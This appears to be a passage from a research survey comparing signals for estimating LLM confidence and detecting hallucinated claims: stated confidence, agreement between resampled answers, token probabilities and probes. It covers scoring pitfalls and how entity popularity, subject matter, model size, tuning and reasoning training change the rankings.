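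Other scores can give undeserved credit. The clearest evidence comes from classification, where a model picks a label instead of writing a long answer. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé tested five signals on four sets of tasks, such as judging a text's sentiment or a question's topic. On one set, Qwen3-32B's stated confidence took only eight different values and was exactly 95% more than half the time.

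The researchers used the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), which shows how accuracy changes as the least certain answers are dropped. A signal that takes few distinct values gives only a few points on this curve, so they had to choose how to fill the gaps. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between neighbouring points, while stepwise interpolation holds accuracy constant until the next point.

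Suppose a signal gives 60 of 100 answers a score of 1, and 54 of them are correct. It gives the other 40 a score of 0.75, and 26 of them are correct. Keeping all the answers gives 80% accuracy, and keeping the first 60 gives 90%. By convention, accuracy is 100% when no answers are left. The areas are:

| Signal | Stepwise | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Two values, as above | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| The same value for every answer | 0.80 | 0.90 |
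| Random values, all different | about 0.80 | about 0.80 |

Linear interpolation can overrate a useless signal, as the middle row shows. A signal that gives every answer the same score still gets 0.90, because the line rises from the real accuracy of 80% to the conventional 100% at the end.

In the real test, this choice changed the order completely:

| Signal (classification only) | Linear AUARC | Rank | Stepwise AUARC | Rank |
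|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, four sampled labels | 0.808 | 1 | 0.683 | 5 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 2 | 0.713 | 4 |
| Stated confidence, two guesses | 0.757 | 3 | 0.731 | 2 |
| Stated confidence, mean of four samples | 0.741 | 4 | 0.734 | 1 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 5 | 0.723 | 3 |

Agreement fell from first to last, while token probability, which takes many different values, kept the same score. Agreement's result under the linear rule is unimpressive, because a signal that gave every answer the same value would score about 0.83. This estimate is (0.652 + 1) / 2, where 0.652 is the score for random confidence and should be close to the model's accuracy.

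Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation, which is clearly better than linear interpolation but gives slightly low scores when answers are tied. A user who wants to drop only some of the tied answers can pick them at random, which in the example with two values would give an area of about 0.88, compared with 0.86 for the stepwise rule.

This result doesn't show that agreement is a poor signal for long answers. Four samples of a single label often agree completely, whereas claims in a biography vary much more, and Bouchard and colleagues' averaged entailment probabilities rarely tie. The leading comparisons on claims rely mainly on AUROC, which doesn't have this problem. PRR results can be affected, because PRR is computed from a similar rejection curve. AUPRC can be affected too, and Jiang and colleagues' plain counts often produce tied scores.

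### Unequal effort

A signal can also rank higher because researchers tried more versions of it. Bouchard and colleagues tried three ways of scoring the agreement between a claim and fresh answers, five scores based on the claim network, and five versions of re-asking, but they report only one version of stated confidence.

The choice of version matters a great deal. The table shows agreement's AUROC minus that of stated confidence, first when agreement means entailment and then when it means only that fresh answers don't contradict the claim:

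| Version of agreement | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, entailment | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.11 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Biographies, no contradiction | +0.07 | +0.09 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Science and geography, entailment | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| Science and geography, no contradiction | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

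If Bouchard and colleagues had tested only the second version, they would have found agreement slightly better than stated confidence on biographies and about equal on science and geography. Entailment was the best of the three versions in all ten combinations, so its advantage isn't luck. But nobody knows whether trying several prompts would have improved stated confidence by a similar amount.

The way the model was asked for its confidence might have affected the ranking, because wording and timing have large effects. On GPT-3.5's biographies, Jiang and colleagues' post-hoc stated confidence scored 0.21 higher than the in-line version, twice the gap between the post-hoc version and agreement. In the classification test, asking for two guesses with a confidence for each raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.66 to 0.69.

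Merdjanovska and colleagues also found a way to get more from the same reply. They used the probabilities of the digits the model could have written:

confidence = 10 × (expected tens digit) + (expected units digit)

A stated confidence can be recalculated by replacing each digit with its expected value. If a model writes "95" but gave the tens digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, the expected tens digit is 8.7. With a certain 5 as the units digit, the confidence becomes 92. On the set where Qwen had stated eight different values, this method produced 630. Reaching 98% accuracy then meant rejecting 28% of the answers instead of 40%. The average AUROC over all four sets rose by only 0.01, so the method mainly offers a finer choice of thresholds. It also requires token probabilities, and not needing them is one of the main advantages of stated confidence.

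The methods also use different amounts of computation. In the classification test, a single stated confidence took 1.7 times as much computation as the label alone, agreement over four samples took 4 times as much, and averaging four stated confidences took 6.8 times as much. Averaging four stated confidences instead of using one raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.68. Part of the lead of a method that uses ten answers may therefore come from the extra sampling, although the gain here was small.

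For probes, the equivalent choice is the layer. On Gemma 3 4B's short answers, for example, a probe on a middle layer beat token entropy, but a probe on the first layer didn't. Researchers who pick the best layer using the test data will overstate how well the probe works on new answers. They should pick it on separate data, as they should for prompts and versions of agreement. (Probes also use labels that most other signals don't get.)

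A fair comparison of signals on long answers should report:

- AUROC both pooled and within answers, with the number of answers that contain both true and false claims
- results for the same units, whether entities, claims or sentences, for every signal
- the share of true claims, and which class the AUPRC detects
- how many different values each signal takes, and how the scoring treats ties
- how many prompts, versions or layers the researchers tried for each signal, and which data they used to choose between them
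- the extra text generation and labelled examples that each signal needed

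## How entity popularity and subject matter reorder the signals

Most of the evidence that agreement between answers beats other signals comes from biographies, where most facts are names, dates and places and many of the people are obscure. The ranking of signals may be particular to biographies, or it may hold across topics, with only the gaps between signals changing. So far, the evidence suggests that agreement beats stated confidence across topics. There is much less evidence on whether the rankings of token probabilities and probes also hold.

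### What rarity should do to each signal

Agreement across fresh answers should be a better signal for little-known people, because a model trained on little text about a person has to invent details, and invented details tend to vary. But a true, obscure detail may also appear in only a few fresh answers. A model can also have a default guess for people it has no information about. If it says every little-known Danish botanist graduated from the University of Copenhagen, all ten fresh answers about one who studied elsewhere may repeat the mistake.

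A rare name can have low token probabilities even when it is correct. Suppose the botanist Marta Velling was born in the village of Tversted, and the model writes the village's name as three tokens with probabilities of 0.62, 0.97 and 0.99. Their product is 0.60. If the model wrongly gives another botanist's birthplace as "Copenhagen", a single token with a probability of 0.65, the product ranks the false claim above the true one. The geometric mean ranks them correctly in this case (0.84 against 0.65), because the later tokens of a rare name are easy to predict once the model has started it.

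Stated confidence may depend on familiarity, so that a model states high confidence in every claim it makes about a famous person. Probes would have a similar weakness if they detected whether the model recognizes the person rather than whether the claim is true. Such a signal can't separate true from false claims within one biography, but it can still have a good AUROC when claims from many biographies are pooled, if claims about famous people are more often true.

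Accuracy rose with a subject's popularity for the ChatGPT of early 2023, but it doesn't for every model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compares 600 subjects in three popularity bands. The share of DeepSeek V3.2's statements that were correct rose with popularity, from 37% to 48%, while GPT-5.4's share fell from 69% to 62%. A signal that mainly measures familiarity would therefore seem better than it is at separating true from false claims in DeepSeek's answers, and worse than it is in GPT-5.4's.

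### What counts as popular

Researchers measure an entity's popularity in several ways. PopQA uses the page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. *Beyond Questions* counts the statements about the subject in Wikidata. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) counts the language editions of Wikipedia that have an article on the subject.

Page views reflect what people read, while the other two measures reflect what volunteers have written. An athlete in the news may have many page views but few Wikidata statements. A subject classed as popular in one study may therefore be classed as obscure in another. None of the three directly measures how often the subject appears in a model's training data, which is what should matter for the signals.

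### Wrong answers about famous and obscure subjects

The clearest evidence on how errors change with popularity comes from short answers. *DECK* (2026) sorts wrong answers to PopQA questions by whether the model repeats them when resampled and by how confident it is. Answers that changed between samples were the largest group for rare subjects, at 38% of errors for GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash and 50% for Llama-3-8B. For popular subjects, the largest group was mistakes that the model repeated with high confidence, at 53% to 87% of errors.

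This fits the idea that agreement works better on rare subjects. But the popular band had only 45 cases, and Llama-3-8B was the only model whose errors there differed clearly from its errors on moderately popular subjects. *DECK* also finds default guesses on rare subjects. When asked for an unknown person's occupation, a model sometimes answers "politician" every time.

Ni and colleagues found more evidence of default guesses. They asked models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. Only 13% of ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces were distinct answers, compared with 79% of its wrong film directors. The wrong birthplaces were mostly well-known cities. Whether errors vary may therefore depend on the type of fact as well as on how obscure the subject is. (Giving many players the same birthplace isn't quite the same as repeating one player's birthplace across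 samples, but a strong default should produce both.)

Token probabilities have a related problem in these short answers. Wrong answers about films and songs had a higher average token probability when they often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as the question's subject. The correlations, which control for the popularity of the subject and the answer, ranged from 0.14 to 0.66 across six models. For example, a model asked for a film's director may name its producer and give that name a fairly high probability. The effect disappeared for basketball players, who rarely appear in the same article as their birthplace.

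The popularity of the question's subject had a much weaker effect on token probability for films and songs. A strong link between the subject and the wrong answer seems to mislead the model there, and this can happen whether the subject is famous or obscure. Correct answers usually had even stronger links, so the strength of the link also helps indicate whether an answer is correct. When Ni and colleagues adjusted the probabilities for popularity, the expected calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

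Confidence can be a poor signal of accuracy when wrong answers are popular. In a multiple-choice test reported in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models' average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether they chose an obscure option or a popular one, but their accuracy fell from 45% for obscure choices to 3% for popular ones. Guessing would normally do far better than 3%, so the test probably contained many popular options that were wrong, and ordinary questions should be less misleading.

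Even so, the signals ranked in the same order on two very different sets of short questions. In Gabriel and Wang's test, stated confidence came last on both, but agreement beat it by 0.13 on PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, and by 0.05 on TriviaQA. One would expect this difference if rarity helps agreement more than it helps stated confidence, although the two sets also differ in other ways.

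### Long answers about famous and obscure people

Computing each signal's AUROC separately for claims about famous and obscure people would directly test whether popularity reorders the signals. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Bouchard and colleagues report this, although both have the scores and labels to do it. The closest substitute for obscure people is Farquhar and colleagues' hand-labelled test on 21 people with little online coverage, where resampling beat both P(True) and another form of self-assessment.

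*SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares several signals across popularity bands. Its probe predicts how often 20 fresh answers contradict a piece of text, counting only the answers that mention the matter. The probe's AUROC was 0.95 for the most famous people and 0.94 for the least famous, and the paper reports that the probe kept its lead over the other signals across the bands.

The labels in this test record whether fresh answers contradict the text, not whether it is false, so the result is weaker support for a stable order than it looks. If a model makes the same mistake in all 20 answers, the label marks the mistake as certain, and a signal that rates it highly is scored as correct. *DECK* found that models often repeat their errors about famous subjects in this way, so the test may miss the errors that would make the signals perform worse on famous people.

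SpanUQ also had people judge 2,000 pieces of text, and their verdicts matched the labels 89% of the time. Splitting these human verdicts by popularity would give a fairer comparison, but only a tenth of the prompts asked for biographies, so it would need more data.

### The same score can mean different things

Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, tested three signals on biographies of 8,541 people: agreement with four newly generated biographies, P(True), and stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. Two small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, wrote the biographies. The researchers divided the people into 77 overlapping groups by nationality, sex, profession and the number of properties in their Wikidata entries.

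They first converted each signal into a probability with Platt scaling, which fits one curve to labelled claims about everyone. Then they measured the average squared gap between the converted scores and the real share of true claims. Taking the square root gives a typical gap in percentage points, shown here for Llama 2:

| Signal | All claims | Worst group | Worst group, using group information |
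|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1.5 | 24 | 8 |
| P(True) | 1.9 | 25 | 8 |
| Stated confidence | 1.1 | 26 | 9 |

Each of the three signals looks well calibrated overall but is badly miscalibrated for at least one group. For agreement, the worst group was people from Europe and the Middle East with fewer than 25 Wikidata properties, and other groups of people with few properties also had large errors. Liu and Wu don't report the direction of the errors, but the scores are probably too high for obscure people. If 80% of all claims with a certain score are true but only 56% of those about obscure people are, a single calibration curve will be about 24 points too high for claims about obscure people.

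The last column shows the effect of adding a term for each group:

log-odds of truth = λ₀ + λ₁ · score + (the sum of λ for each group the person belongs to)

The correction adds the same amount to every claim about the same person, so it doesn't change their order. It makes the probabilities more realistic and can improve the ranking of claims about different people, but it can't help a reader choose which claims in one biography to doubt.

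The three signals' worst-group errors are almost equal, so there is no sign that obscurity hurts stated confidence more than it hurts agreement. This is only weak evidence about how the signals rank, because Liu and Wu measured each group's calibration but not its AUROC. They also name the worst groups only for agreement.

### From people to mountains and nerves

The best evidence on subject matter comes from Bouchard and colleagues, who ran the same signals on biographies and on a new set of 400 prompts. The new prompts ask for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves in the human body and mountains. The table shows AUROC, with the share of true claims for comparison:

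| | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, biographies | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Agreement, science and geography | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Stated confidence, biographies | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence, science and geography | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| True claims, biographies | 72% | 73% | 65% | 79% | 69% |
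| True claims, science and geography | 71% | 69% | 68% | 74% | 73% |

Agreement still separates true from false claims better than stated confidence for all five models, but its lead is smaller because its performance drops more. The models were about equally accurate on the two sets, so harder questions don't explain the drop.

One likely explanation is that omissions are less informative on the new set. So much can be written about iron or Mount Everest that fresh answers leave out many true facts. Consistent with this, Bouchard and colleagues found that counting omissions as evidence against a claim raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.08 on science and geography, which was less than on biographies for every model.

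Another explanation is that the new subjects are all well documented. Bouchard and colleagues chose the 100 subjects in each category with the longest Wikipedia articles, whereas the people in the biographies vary widely in fame. If answers on the new set vary less in reliability, agreement benefits less from identifying whole answers that are unreliable. Consistent with this, the best signal's correlation with the accuracy of whole answers was lower on the new set (0.37 to 0.62, depending on the model) than on biographies (0.60 to 0.74).

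This comparison therefore confounds subject with popularity, as Bouchard and colleagues partly acknowledge when they warn that their results may not apply to less documented subjects. But they found little variation among the four categories, even though nerves and mountains have little in common. The drop may therefore have more to do with what the categories share, such as long articles and open-ended prompts. Repeating the test on biographies of the 100 people with the longest articles could check this. If agreement's AUROC fell to about 0.68 there too, the cause would be popularity, not the scientific subject matter.

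Agreement's lead doesn't always shrink outside biographies, however. Jiang and colleagues tested models on biographies and on long-form PopQA, which covers many kinds of subject. Agreement's lead over post-hoc stated confidence was larger on PopQA than on biographies for GPT-3.5 (0.17 versus 0.10), smaller for Llama 3 (0.09 versus 0.15) and nearly the same for GPT-4.

Many signals seem to separate true from false claims better in biographies than in other material. Bakman and colleagues got higher prediction rejection ratios on biographies than on LongFact, which covers subjects such as chemistry, gaming and geography. Published scores from biographies therefore probably overstate how well the signals work on other subjects, even where the order of the signals is the same.

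### Medicine and tables

Obeso and colleagues' test on HealthBench is the most relevant medical evidence because it uses long answers. The linear probe did about as well there as on LongFact, but the untrained methods did worse, so the probe's lead over the best of them grew from 0.09 to 0.19 on the smaller Llama model and from 0.16 to 0.22 on the larger one. The probes ranked first on both datasets, so the change in subject didn't affect which signal worked best.

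On medical exam questions, difficulty matters more than subject. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), scores based on the first token's probabilities had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.79 on MedQA but 0.45 to 0.47 on the harder MedXpertQA, though both are sets of medical questions with short answers. Another table in the paper lists an AUROC of 0.51 for one of these scores on MedXpertQA, which is still no better than guessing.

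The other signals failed on MedXpertQA too. Agreement across five samples did about as well as chance because the model kept giving the same wrong answer, and stated confidence did worse than chance. Even when the model looked up material for every question, it answered only 27% of a 200-question sample correctly. When a model gets so few questions right, there may be no good signal for telling which answers are true.

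A subject's fame should hardly matter when a model answers questions about a table, because the answer is in the table. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), stated confidence and P(True) scored 0.52 to 0.57 on Llama-3.3-70B's short answers, while three methods that compare repeated answers scored about 0.74 to 0.75. Agreement can therefore far outperform self-assessment even when obscure subjects aren't the reason. The gap varies by model, though, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence scored 0.81 in the same study.

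### Do cut-offs carry over to new subjects?

A program that flags doubtful claims needs a cut-off as well as a good ranking. Choosing the cut-off requires labelled examples, which often come from a different subject than the claims being checked.

Bakman and colleagues tested how well cut-offs carry over on short answers. They chose cut-offs meant to catch a given share of wrong answers, then measured how far the share actually caught on TriviaQA was from the target. They averaged this gap over all targets from 0% to 100%. If the target is 80% and the cut-off catches 63%, for example, the gap is 17 points. The table shows average gaps in percentage points for Llama-3-8B, depending on which questions they used to set the cut-off:

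| Signal (short answers) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token log-probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Similarity of resampled answers | 4.1 | 3.3 | 16.9 |
| P(True) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |
| Probe (SAPLMA) | 4.6 | 2.9 | 14.2 |

Most signals miss their targets by a wide margin when the cut-off is set on mathematics problems. Stated confidence misses its targets even when the cut-off is set on other TriviaQA questions, probably because so many answers get the same score. If half of the wrong answers have a stated confidence of 95%, no cut-off can catch exactly 70% of them. The gap also depends on the model, and on GPT-4o-mini it was never more than 5.5 points for the mean token log-probability.

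Bouchard and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding from claims in Llama 4's long answers that a cut-off can move to a new subject with little loss, as long as the signal stays the same. They chose the cut-off with the best F1 on one of two sets of prompts, biographies or science and geography, and applied it to the other. For agreement, F1 on biographies was 0.840 with the cut-off chosen on biographies and 0.812 with the one chosen on science and geography. F1 on science and geography fell from 0.844 to 0.829 when the cut-off came from biographies.

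These results can both be right because the subject changes much more in one test than in the other. Bakman and colleagues go from mathematics to trivia, which changes the whole task, while Bouchard and colleagues' two sets both ask for facts about something with a Wikipedia article. Bakman and colleagues' move from Natural Questions to TriviaQA is a fairer comparison. For the similarity of resampled answers, the gap was no larger with a cut-off from Natural Questions than with one from TriviaQA itself.

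But F1 also makes the losses in Bouchard and colleagues' test look smaller than they are. Since 69% of Llama 4's biography claims are true, accepting every claim gives an F1 of about 0.81. The cut-off taken from science and geography did no better than this on biographies, so the seemingly small loss of 0.028 was the entire benefit of using a cut-off. On science and geography, even the best cut-off does no better than accepting every claim, so there was almost no benefit to lose.

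The sentence-level results show the same thing. About 41% of the biography sentences are true, so accepting all of them gives an F1 of 0.58. Agreement scored 0.625 with its own cut-off and 0.576 with the transferred one.

Bakman and colleagues' measure tracks the share of false claims caught and doesn't reward accepting every claim, so applying it to Bouchard and colleagues' claims would show how much the cut-offs drift. Until then, it is safer to choose a cut-off using labelled claims about similar subjects of similar fame. If models repeat their errors about famous people more often, as *DECK* suggests, a cut-off chosen on biographies of obscure people will catch a smaller share of the errors in biographies of famous people.

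## How model size, preference tuning and reasoning training reorder the signals

Comparisons between models rarely isolate one cause. In Jiang and colleagues' test, for example, P(True) worked much better on GPT-4's biographies than on GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 is probably the larger model, but OpenAI also trained it on different data and tuned it differently, so size may not be the reason. Tests that change only one of size, tuning and reasoning training are more helpful, because each could affect the signals differently.

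### Larger models judging their own answers

The idea that larger models are better judges of their own answers comes largely from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested four models of the same basic design, with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions, arithmetic problems and programming tasks, then gave P(True) for its own answers. Most measures of self-evaluation improved with size. For the largest model, keeping only answers with P(True) above 0.5 raised accuracy on every task. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that the ability to check an answer improves faster with size than the ability to produce a good one.

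Phalod's multiple-choice results are partly consistent with this. P(True)'s lead over likelihood was larger for the bigger Qwen model on difficult science questions, but not on questions about common misconceptions.

These are all short answers or single tasks. Kadavath and colleagues also mostly used models that had not yet been tuned into chat assistants, so their results may not apply to the tuned models in later comparisons.

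### Size in the claim-level tests

Claim-level tests rarely include several sizes of one model. Fan and colleagues, for example, tested only one size from each family. The closest substitutes are pairs of related models in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues (biographies) and Obeso and colleagues (LongFact entities). The table shows AUROC:

| Models | Signal | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
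| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o | Agreement | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro | Agreement | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Llama 8B and Llama 70B | Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| | Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 |

These pairs don't isolate size perfectly, because OpenAI and Google don't publish their models' sizes and the two Llamas come from different releases (3.1 and 3.3). Still, every signal except the probe does worse on the larger model. Agreement keeps its lead over stated confidence in both pairs. The probe's lead over the best untrained signal grows from 0.09 to 0.16, and by about 0.03 on each of Obeso and colleagues' other two prompt sets.

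Amit and colleagues tested a wider range of models, from 0.5 to 358 billion parameters, and found no evident relationship between a model's accuracy on their computation tasks and how well its confidence ranked correct units above incorrect ones.

Probes may not need a large model either. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) used classifiers on hidden activations to predict whether answers were correct. The best classifiers were about equally accurate for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and only about 1.1 percentage points less accurate for the 1-billion model. *GENUINE* (2025), which trains a graph-based estimator of uncertainty, found clearer gains from larger Llama 2 models on long text than on short answers, where AUROC improved only marginally. How much model size helps trained signals may therefore depend on the length of the answer.

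In models that read images as well as text, the choice of signal matters more than model size. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 across methods but varied little with the model's family, size or generation. P(True) performed best on single sentences, while a measure of how much resampled answers differ in meaning performed best on long answers.

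### Worse signals or harder errors?

A signal can have a lower AUROC on a larger model even if it works just as well as before. Suppose a small model makes ten false claims. Eight have an agreement score of 0.2 and two have 0.9, while every true claim has 0.8, so the AUROC is 0.8. A larger model gets six of the eight low-scoring claims right, and these now score 0.8 too. The four remaining errors have the same scores as before, but only two of them score below the true claims, so the AUROC falls to 0.5.

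In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on facts from a database, so they knew exactly which facts each model had seen. Each fact consisted of a subject, a relation and an object. Given a subject and a relation, a model had to supply the object, and any answer that didn't match the training data counted as a hallucination. The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters, not counting the layers that encode words.

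Hron and colleagues then trained detectors on each model's answers, adjusting only a final layer in some and all the model's weights in others. The detectors with all weights adjusted were better at finding errors in the same model's output. But the detectors' AUPRC was lower for larger language models, so Hron and colleagues conclude that larger models' errors are harder to detect.

The second conclusion isn't secure, because AUPRC falls when errors become rarer, although Hron and colleagues state that it doesn't depend on the error rate. Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. Its flags are correct 89% of the time when half of the answers are wrong, but only 30% of the time when 5% are wrong. The largest, longest-trained model in this study was wrong about 5% of the time on a small set of facts it had seen, so its detector would have had a low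 AUPRC even if its errors were no harder to detect than other models' errors. Computing AUROC from the same scores would show whether they are harder to detect.

The pairs of commercial models provide better evidence that errors become harder to detect, because AUROC doesn't automatically fall when errors become rarer. GPT-4o's biographies contained fewer false claims than GPT-4o-mini's, and both agreement and stated confidence were worse at detecting them. Larger models' errors seem to be harder to detect even though larger models make better detectors, judging by Obeso and colleagues' tests across models.

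A low AUPRC matters to someone running a service, whatever its cause. As a model improves, a larger share of its flagged claims will be true, and human reviewers will spend more of their time on false alarms.

### How tuning pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1

A base model learns to predict text. If 70% of the plausible continuations name Aarhus and 30% name Copenhagen, it does best by giving them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Developers then tune the model to follow instructions and write answers that people prefer. If raters prefer Aarhus, this tuning rewards the model for naming it every time, so its probability can rise towards 1 even though the model has learned nothing new about the fact.

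Suppose a base model answers 400 questions with two options each, and its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Tuning leaves every answer the same but triples its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)):

| Probability before tuning | Correct answers | Probability after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90 of 100 | 0.999 |
| 0.80 | 80 of 100 | 0.985 |
| 0.70 | 70 of 100 | 0.927 |
| 0.60 | 60 of 100 | 0.771 |

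The average probability rises from 0.75 to 0.92 while accuracy stays at 75%. The ECE therefore rises from 0 to 0.17. But the four groups are still in the same order, so the AUROC is 0.67 both before and after tuning.

In this example, a temperature adjustment fixes the calibration by dividing the model's log-odds by a constant, here 3, which restores the original probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that a simple adjustment of this kind made their own preference-tuned models fairly well calibrated on several tests. This suggests that the tuning had mostly made the probabilities more extreme without changing their order much.

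Two works from 2023 made the effect of tuning on calibration widely known. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* found that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and much worse calibrated after tuning. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian and colleagues found that on short questions the stated confidence of tuned models was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities. That finding supported asking a tuned model how sure it is, but it concerned calibration, not how well stated confidence ranks true claims above false ones.

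Tuning could also make resampling less informative. In the example, ten fresh answers to a question in the top group all match the original 35% of the time before tuning, compared with 11% in the group below. After tuning, they all match 99% of the time in the top group and 86% in the group below. Ten samples can hardly distinguish probabilities of 0.999 and 0.985, although the token probabilities still differ. This may be one reason Gabriel and Wang found first-token confidence at least as good as agreement on short answers. Long answers can vary more, and agreement has done well on them even though the main claim-level tests used tuned models.

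### The benchmark of 685,000 responses

The largest recent test of these effects is *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026). One experiment compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the answer's letter as the signal. Most tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter, which the researchers call polarization, though some Mistral models did not. Tuning usually made calibration worse, by varying amounts.

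The other experiment produced the 685,000 responses. Twelve tuned or reasoning models worked through questions from seven science and mathematics datasets, ten times for each prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the models judged each option separately. Müller and colleagues then tested four signals:

- **Answer frequency**, the share of the repeated responses that reached the same answer, was the best calibrated. More frequent answers were correct more often in both the multiple-choice and the arithmetic tasks.
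- **Stated confidence** clustered on a few high values. In models without reasoning training, it had no meaningful relationship with correctness.
- **P(True)** was close to 1 for most responses from several models, and it too had no meaningful relationship with correctness.
- **Claim-conditioned probability (CCP)** fell towards 0 because the researchers multiplied it over the whole response.

The poor result for CCP is weak evidence of how well it works on claims, because CCP multiplies word scores and the product shrinks as the text gets longer. If each of 500 words scores 0.99, the product is only 0.007. A claim contains far fewer words, so its score shrinks much less.

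The benchmark scores only final answers. Responses to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, averaged about 2,400 tokens, but mistakes before the final answer did not affect the score. Answer frequency is also easier to measure here than agreement on a biography, because any two responses can be compared by the option they chose, while another generated biography may omit the claim being checked.

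The results for P(True) differ sharply from those of Kadavath and colleagues, who found it well calibrated when they showed the model examples first. Tuning could explain the difference, since Kadavath and colleagues mainly tested base models. But Müller and colleagues also asked for P(True) after the model had written out its reasoning, which may have made it more likely to rate its answer as true. Neither explanation can be confirmed without testing P(True) on the same model before and after tuning.

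Tuning can also harm signals based on resampling. Müller and colleagues report that Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) grouped resampled short answers by meaning and found good calibration in base models, but that tuning and step-by-step reasoning each destroyed it. In Müller and colleagues' own results, answer frequency was much better calibrated, even though they used tuned models that reasoned. The tasks differ, so answer frequency may be well calibrated on their datasets but not in general.

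### Does polarization destroy the order?

Müller and colleagues argue that a temperature adjustment can't repair severe polarization. They say that once the gap between the top option and the others is very large, differences in the size of that gap are mostly noise. If so, tuning harms ranking as well as calibration. But they didn't test the adjustment, and it worked for Kadavath and colleagues, whose tuned models may have been less polarized.

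Other multiple-choice results suggest that tuning preserves much of the order. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Without step-by-step reasoning, its token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86 on three sets of questions, so they can't be mostly noise.

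The effect probably depends on how each company tunes its models. Müller and colleagues found that models differed more by provider than by size or design. This fits Bouchard and colleagues' finding that the probabilities of whole biographies were informative for GPT models but not for Gemini.

Tuning can also help models recognize the limits of their knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) tested this ability and found that larger models scored higher, but the tuned Vicuna-13B beat the untuned LLaMA-65B. A tuned model may have learned to express its uncertainty in words while its token probabilities became less calibrated.

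None of the three main claim-level comparisons, by Jiang, Bouchard, Fan and their colleagues, tests a base model against its tuned version. Such a test would be awkward because base models often don't follow a request for a biography well. Both versions could instead score the same fixed text, but at least one would then be scoring words it hadn't written, which makes token probabilities much less reliable.

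### What reasoning does to confidence

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer. Amit and colleagues compared them with ordinary tuned models of the same design and size on the long computation tasks in their SALT benchmark. They also asked the ordinary models to think step by step. The comparison is therefore a better test of reasoning than one between unrelated models.

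In the main results, reasoning raised precision (the share of an answer's units that are correct) by 78.2% in relative terms and improved expected calibration error (ECE) by 60.8%, but it lowered AUROC by 23.3%. A drop of that size would take an AUROC of 0.75 to about 0.58, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The appendix gives a much smaller loss. The median drop in AUROC was about 5% for reasoning models, 2% for ordinary models asked to think step by step, and 11.6% for reasoning models given the same request. These drops would lower an AUROC of 0.75 to about 0.71, 0.74 and 0.66. The appendix also gives a smaller improvement in ECE of about 16% for reasoning models. The paper doesn't explain the differences, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

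The better calibration seems to come entirely from the higher accuracy. If a model gives every answer a probability of 0.98, its ECE is 0.38 when 60% of the answers are correct and only 0.03 when 95% are. In both cases its confidence is useless for finding errors. When Amit and colleagues controlled for precision, reasoning had no significant effect on calibration. Higher accuracy may also help only up to a point, since calibration got worse as precision rose among models with precision of at least 0.6.

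Ranking may suffer because the final answer mostly restates a conclusion the model has already reached. Once the model has written that a matrix element is 135, it will give "135" a high probability in the final answer, whether or not the calculation was right. SALT scores only the final answer, so its scores don't reflect any uncertainty during the reasoning.

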